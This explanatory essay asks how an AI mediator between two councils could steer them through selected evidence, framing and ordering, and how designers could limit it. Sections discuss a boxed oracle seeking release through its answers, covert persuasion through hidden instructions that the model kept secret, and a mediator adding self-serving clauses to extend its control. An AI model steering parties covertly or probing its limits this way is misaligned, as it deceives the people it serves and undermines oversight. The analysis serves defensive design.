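Evidence can disprove conspiracy theories because they are claims about what happened. But in many disputes, the parties agree about the facts and want different things. Alder and Birch can't use rainfall records to settle whether old orchards or new households deserve the water more.

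Facts can still influence such choices. Most political issues involve values, and information was the most effective strategy on those too. It also affected what people did with their own money. In another part of the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any of it to Save the Children. An AI that explained what donations achieve increased giving by 21.3 pence per person, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers. But a pound is a small sum, and donating it did not benefit an opponent. A council that stands to lose a fifth of its water has much stronger reasons to resist and lawyers to help it do so.

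A mediator can also influence people by appealing to values. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 336 people whether to change US defence spending. The researchers controlled the content, but chatbots that framed the question in terms of particular values still changed people's budget choices compared with a neutral chatbot. A rule limiting a mediator to accurate facts would not necessarily prevent this.

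The effects may also fade sooner when the question is about policy. In an earlier experiment that used the same method, the reduction in conspiracy beliefs was still present two months later, but on British policy questions AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. The follow-up periods differ, so this comparison is only suggestive. The decline matters for mediation because an agreement binds the parties long after the conversation ends. If Birch's council signs on the afternoon it hears the evidence and has largely returned to its old view by the following spring, it may regret the deal or try to get out of it. A waiting period before signing would help, but a few days might be too short for much of the effect to wear off.

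### Limiting the number of claims

If the number of claims drives persuasion, designers could limit how many a mediator makes. The 2026 study came closest to testing this, with a version of its AI that had to write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters. This version averaged 55 words a message instead of 294 and took about a minute and a half to reply. Claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, to about 70 per cent of the original. It was then as persuasive as the elite debaters were after coaching from the researchers.

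Removing two-thirds of the claims removed less than a third of the effect. Some of that loss may have come from slower replies or shorter messages, which the researchers introduced at the same time. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found no detectable loss when GPT-4 wrote half as many words and made a third fewer claims. The first few claims probably produce much of the effect, so a limit on claims would have to be low to make a large difference.

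It would also make the mediator considerably less useful for helping two councils understand their legal position. People who talked to the slower, briefer AI rated how much they had learned nearly 12 points lower on a 100-point scale, and rated its arguments weaker by about the same amount. They also felt less understood.

Software would probably have to enforce the limit. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the models how long their messages should be, some regularly wrote too much and others too little, and the researchers had to adjust the target every day to get the right average. Counting claims automatically looks practical. In the 2025 study, GPT-4o's counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers, so a filter could hold back any message that exceeded the limit. The mediator would still decide which claims to include, and each choice would matter more if it could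 give Birch's council only three facts.

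## True but selected: how choice, order and framing of evidence steer

A mediator limited to giving Birch's council three true facts can still steer it by choosing which three. *Just the Facts* and the other persuasion experiments tested ordinary people, who might respond to a long list or a confident tone. But *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that whoever controls the evidence can influence even a perfectly rational listener who knows exactly what that person is doing.

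### The prosecutor and the judge

In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, while the judge wants the correct verdict. Both initially put the chance of guilt at 30 per cent, and the judge will convict if it reaches 50 per cent.

The prosecutor designs the investigation by deciding whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness, and then has to report the full result. Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always uncovers the truth, the judge convicts the 30 per cent of defendants who are guilty.

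A less accurate investigation suits the prosecutor better. The best one incriminates every guilty defendant and also three in seven of the innocent. For 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Guilty | Innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Incriminating result | 30 | 30 |
| Clearing result | 0 | 40 |

Half of the 60 defendants with an incriminating result are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict all 60, even though the judge knows that only 30 of the 100 defendants are guilty.

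This works because the investigation clears 40 innocent people. The prosecutor loses no convictions by clearing them, since the judge would have acquitted them anyway, and it makes guilt more likely among everyone else. If the judge is rational, the only limit is that the judge's average belief after the investigation must equal the belief beforehand. Here the average is (0.6 × 50%) + (0.4 × 0%) = 30%. If *p* is the initial chance of guilt and *t* is the chance at which the judge convicts, the prosecutor's highest possible conviction rate is *p*/*t*, as long as *p* is below *t*.

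The investigation does not make the judge's verdicts more accurate. Following it produces 70 correct verdicts out of 100, the same number as acquitting everyone would have.

### A study of the reservoir

Suppose Birch's council has to accept or reject Alder's plan for the reservoir. It thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the plan would leave Birch enough water in a severe drought, and it will accept if the chance is at least 50 per cent. A mediator that wants the council to accept commissions a computer simulation of the plan. A century of rainfall records would settle the question, but the mediator picks a shorter record, on which an adequate plan always passes and an inadequate one passes three times in seven. Even though the council knows this, there is a 60 per cent chance that it will accept.

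The mediator could do the same without commissioning anything, by adopting a rule for which existing documents to show. Kamenica and Gentzkow give as examples a school that reports only broad grades and an agency that chooses how to score hospitals. An AI mediator that followed a published selection rule would be in a similar position, so publishing the rule would not be enough to stop it from steering.

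The calculation assumes that the mediator reports the result honestly, that both sides start with the same estimate, and that the mediator controls all the evidence. After a pass, the council has equal reason to accept or reject, so even a little independent information would be valuable to it.

Whether the decision is yes-or-no also matters. In another of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a lobbyist funds research to influence a politician who can choose any policy on a scale. Depending on how closely their aims match, the lobbyist generally does best by paying for either a study that reveals everything or no study at all. This result depends on the preferences assumed in the example, but it suggests that a mediator has more to gain from a misleading study when the parties must vote on a fixed package than when they can adjust the terms.

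The council can also protect itself by demanding more certainty. The table assumes that the mediator adapts its study to whatever the council requires:

| Certainty Birch requires | Chance that Birch accepts | Chance that Birch decides correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 75% | 40% | 90% |
| 90% | 33% | 97% |
| 100% | 30% | 100% |

The requirement is hard to keep to. If a study leaves the council 60 per cent sure that the plan is adequate, accepting the plan is then the better choice, even if the council had promised to wait for 75 per cent. A mediator that expects the council to accept at 60 per cent has no reason to commission a better study.

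Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other form of communication would give the prosecutor a higher conviction rate than this one. A perfectly rational judge would convict at most 60 per cent of the time, however eloquent the prosecutor was. So if Birch's councillors were perfectly rational, banning advocacy would not reduce the maximum influence of a mediator that could still choose the study. Real councillors do not respond to advocacy with perfect rationality, so the ban may still protect them.

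The method is hard to extend to several listeners who receive private messages and care about what the others will do. Many mediations fit this description, so this ceiling may not apply to a mediator that holds private sessions with each council.

### Why hiding a known study can fail

The prosecutor chose the investigation before knowing the result, but a mediator may already have the results and choose which to show. In separate 1981 papers on this case, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom concluded, more reassuringly, that if the mediator can stay silent but can't lie, a sceptical reader will work out what it is hiding.

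Suppose a study has found in how many of ten dry summers Alder's plan would leave Birch enough water. Every answer from zero to ten is equally likely, and the council knows that the mediator has the study and wants the plan to pass. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. If silence told the council nothing, it would expect the average, which is five summers. A mediator with a result of six or more would therefore show it.
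2. Silence now means a result between zero and five, with an average of 2.5. A mediator with a three, four or five would therefore show it too.
3. Silence now means zero, one or two, with an average of one, so a mediator with a two would show it.
4. That leaves zero and one, with an average of a half, so a mediator with a one would show it. Silence can then only mean zero.

The mediator gains nothing by withholding the study, because the council then assumes the worst about its results. For the same reason, letting the prosecutor conceal an investigation's result would change nothing if the judge knew which investigation had taken place and could verify any claim about it. Scepticism protects the council when the mediator hides results from a study the council knows about, but not when the mediator chooses a convenient study.

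### Readers who do not know what exists

This reasoning fails when the council can't tell whether the mediator has anything to hide. Suppose there is only a 50 per cent chance that the mediator has a study. It might then be silent because it has no study, so the council can't assume the worst. The mediator will hide any result showing enough water in zero to four summers out of ten, and a council that hears nothing will expect enough in about 4.1. Even if the study found that Birch would run short every summer, the mediator can keep the council's estimate above four by saying nothing.

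*What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a salesman whose chart of lifetime costs favours one furnace. A buyer can check the chart without knowing what other charts the salesman might have shown. The problem is worse for a council using an AI mediator in a dispute, because the mediator can draw on millions of documents and the council doesn't know which of them are relevant.

Scepticism also requires the reader to know which outcome the presenter favours. The council can read the mediator's silence as bad news about Alder's plan only if it knows that the mediator favours the plan. Customers know that a salesman wants to sell them something, but parties expect a mediator to be neutral, so they don't know which way to correct for what it leaves out.

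Many people are not sceptical enough about withheld information, even in simple cases. In the experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), players with private information revealed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many of the other players trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback. Two towns that negotiate over a reservoir once in a generation will get hardly any such feedback.

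People may feel better informed when they have seen only one side. In Wang and colleagues' experiment on product reviews and AI summaries, participants could comment on whether they had all the information they needed. Judging by these comments, 89 per cent felt sufficiently informed when the reviews and summary were all positive or all negative, compared with 81 per cent when the summary and reviews conflicted. But some asked for reviews from the other side or for the overall distribution of ratings.

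A mediator can also select different facts for different people. In *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure*, Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2019) model companies and political campaigns that learn people's preferences and use them to decide what to disclose. This can benefit both sides, depending partly on the level of competition and on whether people are wary. A mediator that told farmers about irrigation and households about bills might be helpful. But it could also use what it knows about each council's preferences to show that council only the advantages of one plan.

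### What rival sources can repair

Letting each side present its own evidence, as courts do, is not always enough to counter selective evidence. The truth should come out if somebody always wants it known and can prove it, but Milgrom and Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition is not generally enough to protect a decision maker who is unsophisticated or poorly informed. A sophisticated and well-informed decision maker may not need competition between the sides.

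Competition can even reduce the amount of information. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, give an example with two drug companies. Each company's drug has a 20 per cent chance of working well for any given patient. Half of the patients will always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half will buy only a drug that is more likely than not to work well for them. Each company can either reveal whether its own drug suits a patient or reveal nothing. The table shows the share of patients who buy from company 1 and company 2, in that order:

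| | Company 2 reveals nothing | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 reveals nothing** | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| **Company 1 reveals** | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

Each company sells more by revealing nothing about how well its drug worked, whatever its rival does. So both reveal nothing and each sells to 25 per cent of patients, although each would sell to 34 per cent if both revealed this information. The problem would go away if each could also reveal how well its rival's drug worked.

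Gentzkow and Kamenica prove a general version of this. Competing sources are certain to reveal at least as much as colluding ones, whatever their aims, only if each source could reveal as much alone as all of them could together. In the water dispute, Birch should therefore be free to submit evidence about Alder's orchards as well as its own households. It also needs access to the relevant records, because its right to submit evidence is worth much less if only Alder has the irrigation data.

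When sources take turns presenting evidence, each may withhold some for fear that the other will respond by revealing something worse. Asking both councils to submit their evidence at the same time removes this reason to withhold it.

The theory also assumes that producing evidence requires no resources and that no source can drown out another with useless messages. Language models make the second assumption unrealistic, since either council could use one to submit a thousand pages overnight. The mediator would then have to summarise them, which would restore much of the power that competition was supposed to remove.

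### Balanced results under a one-sided summary

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a summary can matter when readers also have balanced evidence. In the experiment, 2,004 Americans saw a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had twelve results in random order, with four describing benefits, four describing harms and four neutral. Some pages also had a 100-word summary by GPT-4o, which covered only the benefits or only the harms and added no new information.

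The summaries still changed people's attitudes. People who saw the benefits rated the product or practice 0.38 points higher on a six-point scale than people who saw no summary, and those who saw the harms rated it 0.40 points lower. The two groups therefore ended up nearly 0.8 points apart, although both summaries were selected from the same twelve results. Summaries of harms also affected what people intended to do and which policies they supported, while summaries of benefits had no clear effect on either.

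Summaries at the top of the page affected attitudes more than summaries in the middle. In separate analyses of the two kinds of summary, this increase was statistically significant only for summaries of harms, at 0.26 points. Placement made no clear difference to intentions or policy views.

People who knew less about a topic were more influenced by the summaries of benefits. This is a concern for mediation because councillors are likely to rely most on a summary when the subject is technical, such as groundwater flow. But participants had nothing at stake and could not click on the results to read further. Some of the material was also factually wrong, as the researchers told participants afterwards, so the study did not test only true statements.

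Wang and colleagues' 2026 experiment found a larger effect of order. Their estimates imply that an AI summary moved people's attitudes by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when people read it before the reviews and about 0.4 points when they read it after them. Negative summaries moved people further than positive ones, especially when the summary came first. A mediator that began with the risks of rejecting a plan could therefore have more influence than one that began with the plan's benefits, even if both presented the same evidence.

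The researchers made the opposing summaries by rewriting real ones, for instance changing "easy to use" to "difficult to use". The experiment therefore measured the effects of order and tone, not of selecting from a mixed set of reviews.

### Changes of framing that nobody requested

The researchers in these experiments made the summaries one-sided on purpose, but a model may also change a text's emphasis when asked only to summarise it. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), four models summarised 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then classified each original and each summary as positive, negative or neutral.

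The classification changed in 22 per cent of cases on average. Most of these changes were to or from neutral, and complete reversals were rare. In one example, a customer praised a tablet at length before deciding to return it. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary kept the main complaints but shortened the praise, and the classification went from neutral to negative. Some of the measured changes may not be real, because the classifier makes mistakes.

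The four models were GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3, Llama 3.2 and Phi-3-mini, all released in 2023 and 2024. They are far weaker than the models of late 2026, so the 22 per cent is not a reliable estimate for a mediator built today. A developer could still run the same test on a mediator's summaries, and also check whether the changes favour one party.

Telling a model to be fair made little difference. An instruction to act as an unbiased summariser, leave nothing out and preserve the sentiment changed the rate for the larger Llama model from 14.5 to 15.2 per cent on reviews and from 21.9 to 21.0 per cent on news. None of the 18 remedies Alessa and colleagues tried solved every problem they measured. Newer models follow instructions much better, but a developer would still need to measure the result.

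### What a citation check establishes

Many designs for restricted mediators would require a citation for every factual claim. A careful check establishes whether the source exists, whether it contains the cited passage, and whether that passage supports the claim. These checks are worth doing because listeners in the persuasion experiments were bad at spotting false claims.

Software can do the first two checks by matching text. The third takes judgement, because a passage about average rainfall may not support a claim about droughts. A model doing this check should compare the claim with the passage rather than rely on its memory. When Alessa and colleagues asked Llama 3 to judge true news items and falsified versions without any source, it got both versions right only 26 per cent of the time for events before its training ended and 21 per cent for later ones. Current models contain far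 more information, but they may still be wrong about an obscure local water record.

Citation accuracy depends on the model, the documents and how strictly the checker defines support, so a general figure would be a poor guide to a particular mediator's accuracy. Developers should test each system on documents like the ones it will use. They should report how many claims have a citation separately from how many citations support the claim, because a mediator scored only on the second measure could get a perfect score by citing only its safest claims.

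A mediator can get a perfect score and still select evidence unfairly. Suppose courts have decided 40 relevant cases, 24 for the older user of the water and 16 for the newer one. A mediator that favours Alder cites five of the 24, and one that favours Birch cites five of the 16. Both mediators pass because every citation is accurate, but they give the councils opposite impressions of the law.

An auditor can detect this only by comparing the cited cases with all 40. Even that may be inconclusive in a single dispute, because five cases picked at random would all favour Alder about 6 per cent of the time. But the chance of this happening in three such disputes in a row is less than one in 3,000. A human mediator may never handle enough similar disputes for this kind of test, whereas biased selection would be much easier to detect in an AI mediator that handles thousands of disputes. The auditor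 would also need to allow for legitimate reasons to prefer certain cases, such as how recent they are or which court decided them.

### Letting each party nominate sources

Letting each council choose evidence deals most directly with unfair selection, because the council that would lose from an omission can correct it. This works best if both councils can submit evidence about any part of the dispute, at the same time and within the same page limit.

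However, neither council will nominate evidence that both would prefer to ignore. If the reservoir's dam needs expensive repairs, both might keep quiet to avoid paying for them. They might also leave out evidence about people outside the negotiation, such as a village downstream. A mediator limited to the parties' sources would miss these facts. Letting the mediator add its own sources would be better, as long as it labels them and gives both councils time to respond.

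A party may also withhold evidence that supports its own case. If Alder has a survey showing that extra water would be very valuable to its orchards, publishing it might win sympathy, but it would also show Birch how much Alder could afford to pay.

Unequal resources are another weakness. A council with three lawyers will find better sources than one with a part-time clerk. Giving each side its own AI research assistant could narrow the gap. Work by Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), which Gentzkow and Kamenica discuss, offers some theoretical support for this arrangement. When gathering information takes effort that nobody can observe, two advocates with opposing interests can be better value than one neutral investigator. The argument is weaker for software, whose effort is easier to monitor, but a council might still trust an assistant that worked only for it.

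### Equal quotas

A quota gives each side the same number of facts or the same amount of space. This prevents crude imbalances, such as nine facts for one side and three for the other, but the mediator can still pick Alder's strongest evidence and Birch's weakest. The simplest solution is to let each council choose the evidence for its own quota.

Listing equal numbers of cases for each side can make one-sided evidence look balanced, so the mediator should also state the totals next to the list, such as 24 of the 40 court cases for the older user. Some participants in Wang and colleagues' study requested something similar, the distribution of ratings. The totals depend on which cases count as relevant, so the councils should agree on that before anyone knows the totals.

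A quota for the evidence also does little good if the summary above it is unbalanced, as in Xu and colleagues' experiment, so the quota would have to cover the summary too.

### Random order

Shuffling the evidence prevents the mediator from always putting one side first, but whichever side comes first still has an advantage. If all of Birch's councillors receive the same shuffled list, chance could favour Alder as much as a biased mediator would. It would be better to show half of the councillors Alder's evidence first and the other half Birch's, so that the effects roughly cancel out when they vote.

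Shuffling can also make evidence harder to follow. A later judgment may overrule an earlier one, and a hydrologist's conclusions make little sense to someone who hasn't seen the measurements. Designers could keep such items together in order and shuffle only the groups.

If a model writes a summary of the evidence, it should do so before the evidence is shuffled. When Alessa and colleagues shuffled the sentences of product reviews before the larger Llama model summarised them, the rate of framing changes rose from 14.5 to 21.2 per cent. The summary should appear after the evidence, although busy councillors may then skip the evidence to get to it.

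### Verbatim quotation

A mediator that can only quote cannot soften a criticism or add an alarming adjective, and software can easily check its quotations against the source. But the mediator can still choose what to quote. The tablet review contains both "This is a fun, useful tablet for the price" and "I am disappointed". Either quotation would pass a citation check without representing the review as a whole.

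Participants in Wang and colleagues' study read four real customer reviews of each product, either all favourable or all unfavourable. Overall, these reviews influenced people about as much as the AI summaries did, but they had more influence when the two conflicted. Quoting sources directly may therefore make a biased selection more convincing, because readers can see that the words are genuine.

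Showing the surrounding paragraph and linking to the full document would help, as would letting the other council add a passage from the same source. But a judgment that takes one sentence to summarise may need a page of quotation, and Birch's councillors might read only the first few pages.

### A record of the search

Requiring the mediator to publish a record of its searches would address the problem of unknown evidence more directly. Medical journals similarly require researchers to enter a clinical trial in a public register before they enrol anyone, so readers can find out that the trial exists even if nobody publishes the results. The system that runs an AI mediator's searches could automatically log every query, every document it returned and every study the mediator commissioned.

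If a document in the log is missing from the briefing, the councils can ask why and can again draw conclusions from its omission. The log would not show searches the mediator chose not to run. A mediator that favoured Alder might search for "orchard losses in drought" and never for "household water shortages". Each council should therefore be able to add its own searches, and the mediator should have to run them before it writes the briefing.

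## What a mediator with its own goal could do through a narrow channel

Most experiments on restricted designs, including those on the AI Reflector and the Habermas Machine, used a model with nothing to gain from the result. If the mediator or the company running it preferred one outcome, Alder and Birch would want to know the worst the mediator could do within the rules.

### An oracle that picks from a list

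Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) studied an extreme version of this problem in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. An oracle is an AI system that can affect the world only by answering questions. They assume that the oracle is extremely intelligent, that it would gain most by escaping its confinement, and that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it. If its answers were unrestricted, such an oracle would find that answer and give it.

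A low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a list of answers that people believe to be safe. It can't give a dangerous answer that isn't on the list, however clever it is. The most extreme version answers one question with yes or no. Designers could allow longer answers if they could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and keep every answer shorter than that.

In the water dispute, the two councils could write 20 statements about the reservoir and let the mediator show five of them. It could not then flatter Birch's councillors or invent a court judgment, even if it had worked out exactly what would persuade them.

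The design is less suited to questions whose answers can influence the outcome. If an oracle names the share that will rise fastest, investors may buy it and make the answer come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider these the worst questions to ask, because the oracle determines the outcome instead of describing it. "Which deal would both towns accept?" is one of these questions. Once the mediator names a deal, each council may accept it because it expects the other to.

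The restriction also has a drawback. *Contest*, a post that offered $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle, warns that users can no longer ask whatever they like or hold long discussions to clarify terms. Much of a mediator's work in a private session is that kind of discussion.

### Counting the possible outputs

However much a mediator knows about both councils, it can use that knowledge to affect them in only two ways if it has only two possible outputs. A choice between two outputs carries at most one bit of information, and each further bit doubles the number of possible outputs.

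Suppose the mediator chooses five of the 20 statements and puts them in order. It has 20 choices for first place, 19 for second, and so on:

20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16 = 1,860,480

The mediator can choose and order five statements in 1,860,480 ways, which is about 20.8 bits. If software then shuffles the list at random, the mediator controls only which five statements appear. Each set of five has 120 possible orders, so there are 1,860,480 ÷ 120 = 15,504 possible sets, or about 13.9 bits.

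Free text carries far more information than the ordered list. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) supports the old estimate of about one bit per letter of printed English, which is low because readers can predict much of a text from what came before. At that rate, a page of 3,000 characters would carry about 3,000 bits. The true figure may be lower, because *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) found that text becomes still more predictable as a model sees more of what precedes it. Even at half a bit per character, a page would carry about 70 times as much as the list.

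| What the mediator may do | Possible outputs | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Answer yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| Choose 5 of 20 statements, in random order | 15,504 | 13.9 |
| Choose and order 5 of 20 statements | 1,860,480 | 20.8 |
| Choose and order 10 of 50 approved questions | About 37 quadrillion | 55 |
| Write a page of text | A number with over 900 digits | About 3,000 |

The count has to include everything the mediator controls. For example, if it can send its list at any minute of an eight-hour day, the choice of minute adds 8.9 bits, which a fixed schedule would remove.

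A menu is also hard to check in advance. The councils could read all 20 statements in a few minutes, but spending one minute on each of the 15,504 possible sets of five would take about 258 hours. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that answers can be safe separately and dangerous in combination. Each statement about drought damage might be fair, but a list of five could still give a very lopsided picture.

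### What the count leaves out

Bits measure how many different things a mediator could say, not how much they would affect a decision. A page on the history of the reservoir might carry 3,000 bits and change nobody's vote. But if Birch's council is split four to four with one member undecided, a mediator that can only answer "accept" or "reject" could decide the vote with a single bit. The simulation in the Bayesian persuasion example had similar influence, although it could only report a pass or a fail.

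The count can also understate the value of a good rule. Suppose each council writes ten of the 20 statements, and at least two of the five the mediator shows must come from each council. This reduces the number of possible sets only from 15,504 to 10,800, or from 13.9 bits to 13.4, but it excludes every set with four or five statements from one council.

Random selection can weaken the mediator's control further. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes quantilization, in which a system picks at random from the good-enough options in a trusted set instead of always taking the best one. The mediator could rank all 15,504 sets by usefulness, and software could then draw one at random from the top tenth. A mediator that needed one exact combination would get it at most once in about 1,550 attempts, and its ranking would contribute at most 3.3 bits to the choice.

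This works less well if many combinations would serve the mediator's purpose. If 5 per cent of the combinations would push Birch towards Alder's plan, the mediator could rank all of them in the top tenth, and one of them would come up half the time. *Embedded Agency* also warns that designers can keep tightening the cut-off to get better results, raising the risk until the system fails, possibly without warning.

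### A seller that controls only the order

The most direct test of how much a restriction limits someone with a goal comes from online shopping. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to receive. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people who chose at random would pick a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time.

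| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

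Each person was scored on the share of the books they named as promoted that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no promotion. The detection score is the average across people.

Free persuasion raised the share of sponsored choices about 41 points above chance, while list order alone in the chatbot raised it by less than seven. Allowing the seller only to order the list therefore removed about five-sixths of its influence. Labels reduced the share much less, from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent, and that fall was not statistically significant.

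However, a mediator could probably do more with a list than this seller did. The sponsored books were chosen at random, but a mediator could promote the deal most likely to tempt a particular council and leave out the strongest alternative. The chatbot that controlled only the order still talked to people, but it wasn't instructed to promote anything in conversation. But Birch's councillors would study five options for their water supply more carefully than most people study a list of e-books.

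People hardly ever noticed influence through order, so a council is unlikely to complain about it.

### Eight weeks of disguised argument

A mediator that can write freely could try to hide its advocacy in ordinary conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how well this works with 3,160 registered voters in three American states. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to a new general-purpose chatbot. For the next eight weeks, some used a version with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The chatbot was told to do this in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted naturally.

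The others used the ordinary version. At the end, some of them also had one conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, too little to distinguish from zero. A single open conversation moved it by 21 percentage points. On a scale that combined three questions, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, respectively.

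The gap is partly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people whose chatbot had the hidden instruction never encountered the subject. Those who received the arguments still moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations, so the brevity of the remarks probably mattered too. The median number of words about basic income was 54 in covert conversations and 212 in the open one.

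Disguise therefore seems to greatly reduce a persuader's influence, as it did in the bookshop. The disguise was also imperfect, since people whose chatbot had the hidden instruction were slightly more likely to find it biased and slightly less willing to keep using it.

This would be easier for a mediator, because Alder and Birch come to it specifically to talk about water. In a pilot closer to that situation, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions either to present social media's benefits for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations compared with the balanced one, about five times the effect of the eight-week campaign. The shift had fallen to 0.10 after three weeks and nearly vanished after nine, but Alder and Birch could sign an agreement before it faded.

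None of this shows that menus are safe, because the chatbot had to change people's opinions, whereas a menu can change the outcome without doing so. If the mediator leaves out a new pipeline, Birch's councillors may still believe that a pipeline is the best solution but vote for rationing because it is the best option listed.

### Who controls the restriction

In Velez and colleagues' experiment, the covert advocate differed from the ordinary chatbot only in a paragraph of hidden instructions. Asking the chatbot about these instructions would not have revealed them, because the default model kept them secret in tests. The researchers also used a second model to remove closing paragraphs that seemed to force basic income into the conversation. This made the advocacy harder to notice, though a similar filter could be used to remove advocacy from a mediator's messages.

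Restricting a mediator through instructions is therefore useful mainly when the operator is honest and the model has no goal of its own. Otherwise, the operator can rewrite the instructions or the model can look for loopholes in them.

Restricting the mediator through its interface limits both, but only if someone other than the vendor controls the interface. If the vendor can add a twenty-first statement or switch off the shuffling, the councils are relying on its promise not to. They could avoid this by having an independent organisation host the list, shuffle the statements and keep the records.

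### Small biases over many mediations

A system can also push in one direction without anyone intending it. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three discussed how to divide money among charities, with $7,200 of real donations at stake. In the larger of two studies, with 675 people, some discussions had no facilitator. In others, an AI facilitator either summarised the discussion or stepped in when it detected problems such as hasty agreement.

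Neither facilitator had instructions to favour any charity. Yet compared with people whose discussions had no facilitator, people gave the Global Fund for Women 3.8 percentage points less after discussions with the summarising facilitator and 5.5 points less after discussions with the other. Transcripts suggest that the facilitators made unusual proposals more influential by repeating them. The researchers had not planned this analysis and looked at nine charities, so the result needs confirming. Facilitation did not significantly increase agreement, but people preferred having a facilitator.

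Biases of this size could matter a lot when one system handles many cases. Suppose a mediator settles 100,000 disputes over rental deposits a year and moves each settlement $10 towards the landlord. No tenant would notice, but tenants as a group would lose $1 million a year. The mediator could do this through a channel as narrow as the choice of which of two reasonable figures to show first.

The bias is also easier to measure across many cases. Suppose settlements have a standard deviation of about $200, and a court randomly sends half of the cases to a different mediator. With 100,000 cases, the margin of error on the difference between the two averages would be about $2.50, so a $10 difference would be obvious. With 100 cases, the margin would be nearly $80.

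A mediator that cares about future cases could also add a harmless-looking clause to every agreement, such as one that sends later disagreements back to it, until it controlled how a whole region settles its disputes. For a similar reason, Armstrong and O'Rourke require an oracle's reward to depend only on its current answer. Training a mediator to care about one dispute at a time would remove the model's reason to add such clauses, but its owner would still have a reason to want them.

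### Options that the parties write

If the councils write all the options, the mediator can't introduce a deal that nobody in the dispute wants. But it could still influence what the councillors write if it speaks to them first, so they should write their options before any private session. They should also avoid drafting the options with the model that runs the mediator, because the model's preferences would then influence them.

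The list should also include "none of these", in a fixed place and with fixed wording. *Towards Selection as Power* (2026), which proposes limits on AI agents' decisions, treats taking no action as a full outcome of the selection process. It warns that a system may otherwise shape the candidates so that declining them all is unlikely. The right to decline is still worth little if the fallback is bad, as with the water board's budget.

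### Several mediators and the faults they share

The councils could also ask mediators from two or three companies to choose from the same 20 statements, and then the councils could compare the lists. This should work fairly well against an owner with a secret goal, because a rival company would have no reason to promote the same deal. If one mediator left out the pipeline, another would probably include it.

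It works less well against faults that the mediators have in common. Systems built on one model will tend to mishandle the same kinds of dispute and lean towards the same side, whatever brand name they carry. Different models also make many of the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their error rates and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the rate is

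*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose each of two mediators accepts 10 per cent of false claims about the law. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 1 per cent of the time. Using one method of reading models' internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 within families of models and 0.26 between them, which would raise that rate to 4.2 and 3.3 per cent respectively. Choosing a mediator from a different family would therefore help only a little. In their data, the rate of shared errors was 9.8 per cent within families and 8.9 per cent between them, and a second method slightly reversed the order.

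Adding more models has a similar limit. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges provided only about as much independent information as two. All nine were wrong on the same 5.1 per cent of items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test.

A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. But at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. Councils that use several mediators should therefore examine where the mediators disagree, instead of accepting the majority answer.

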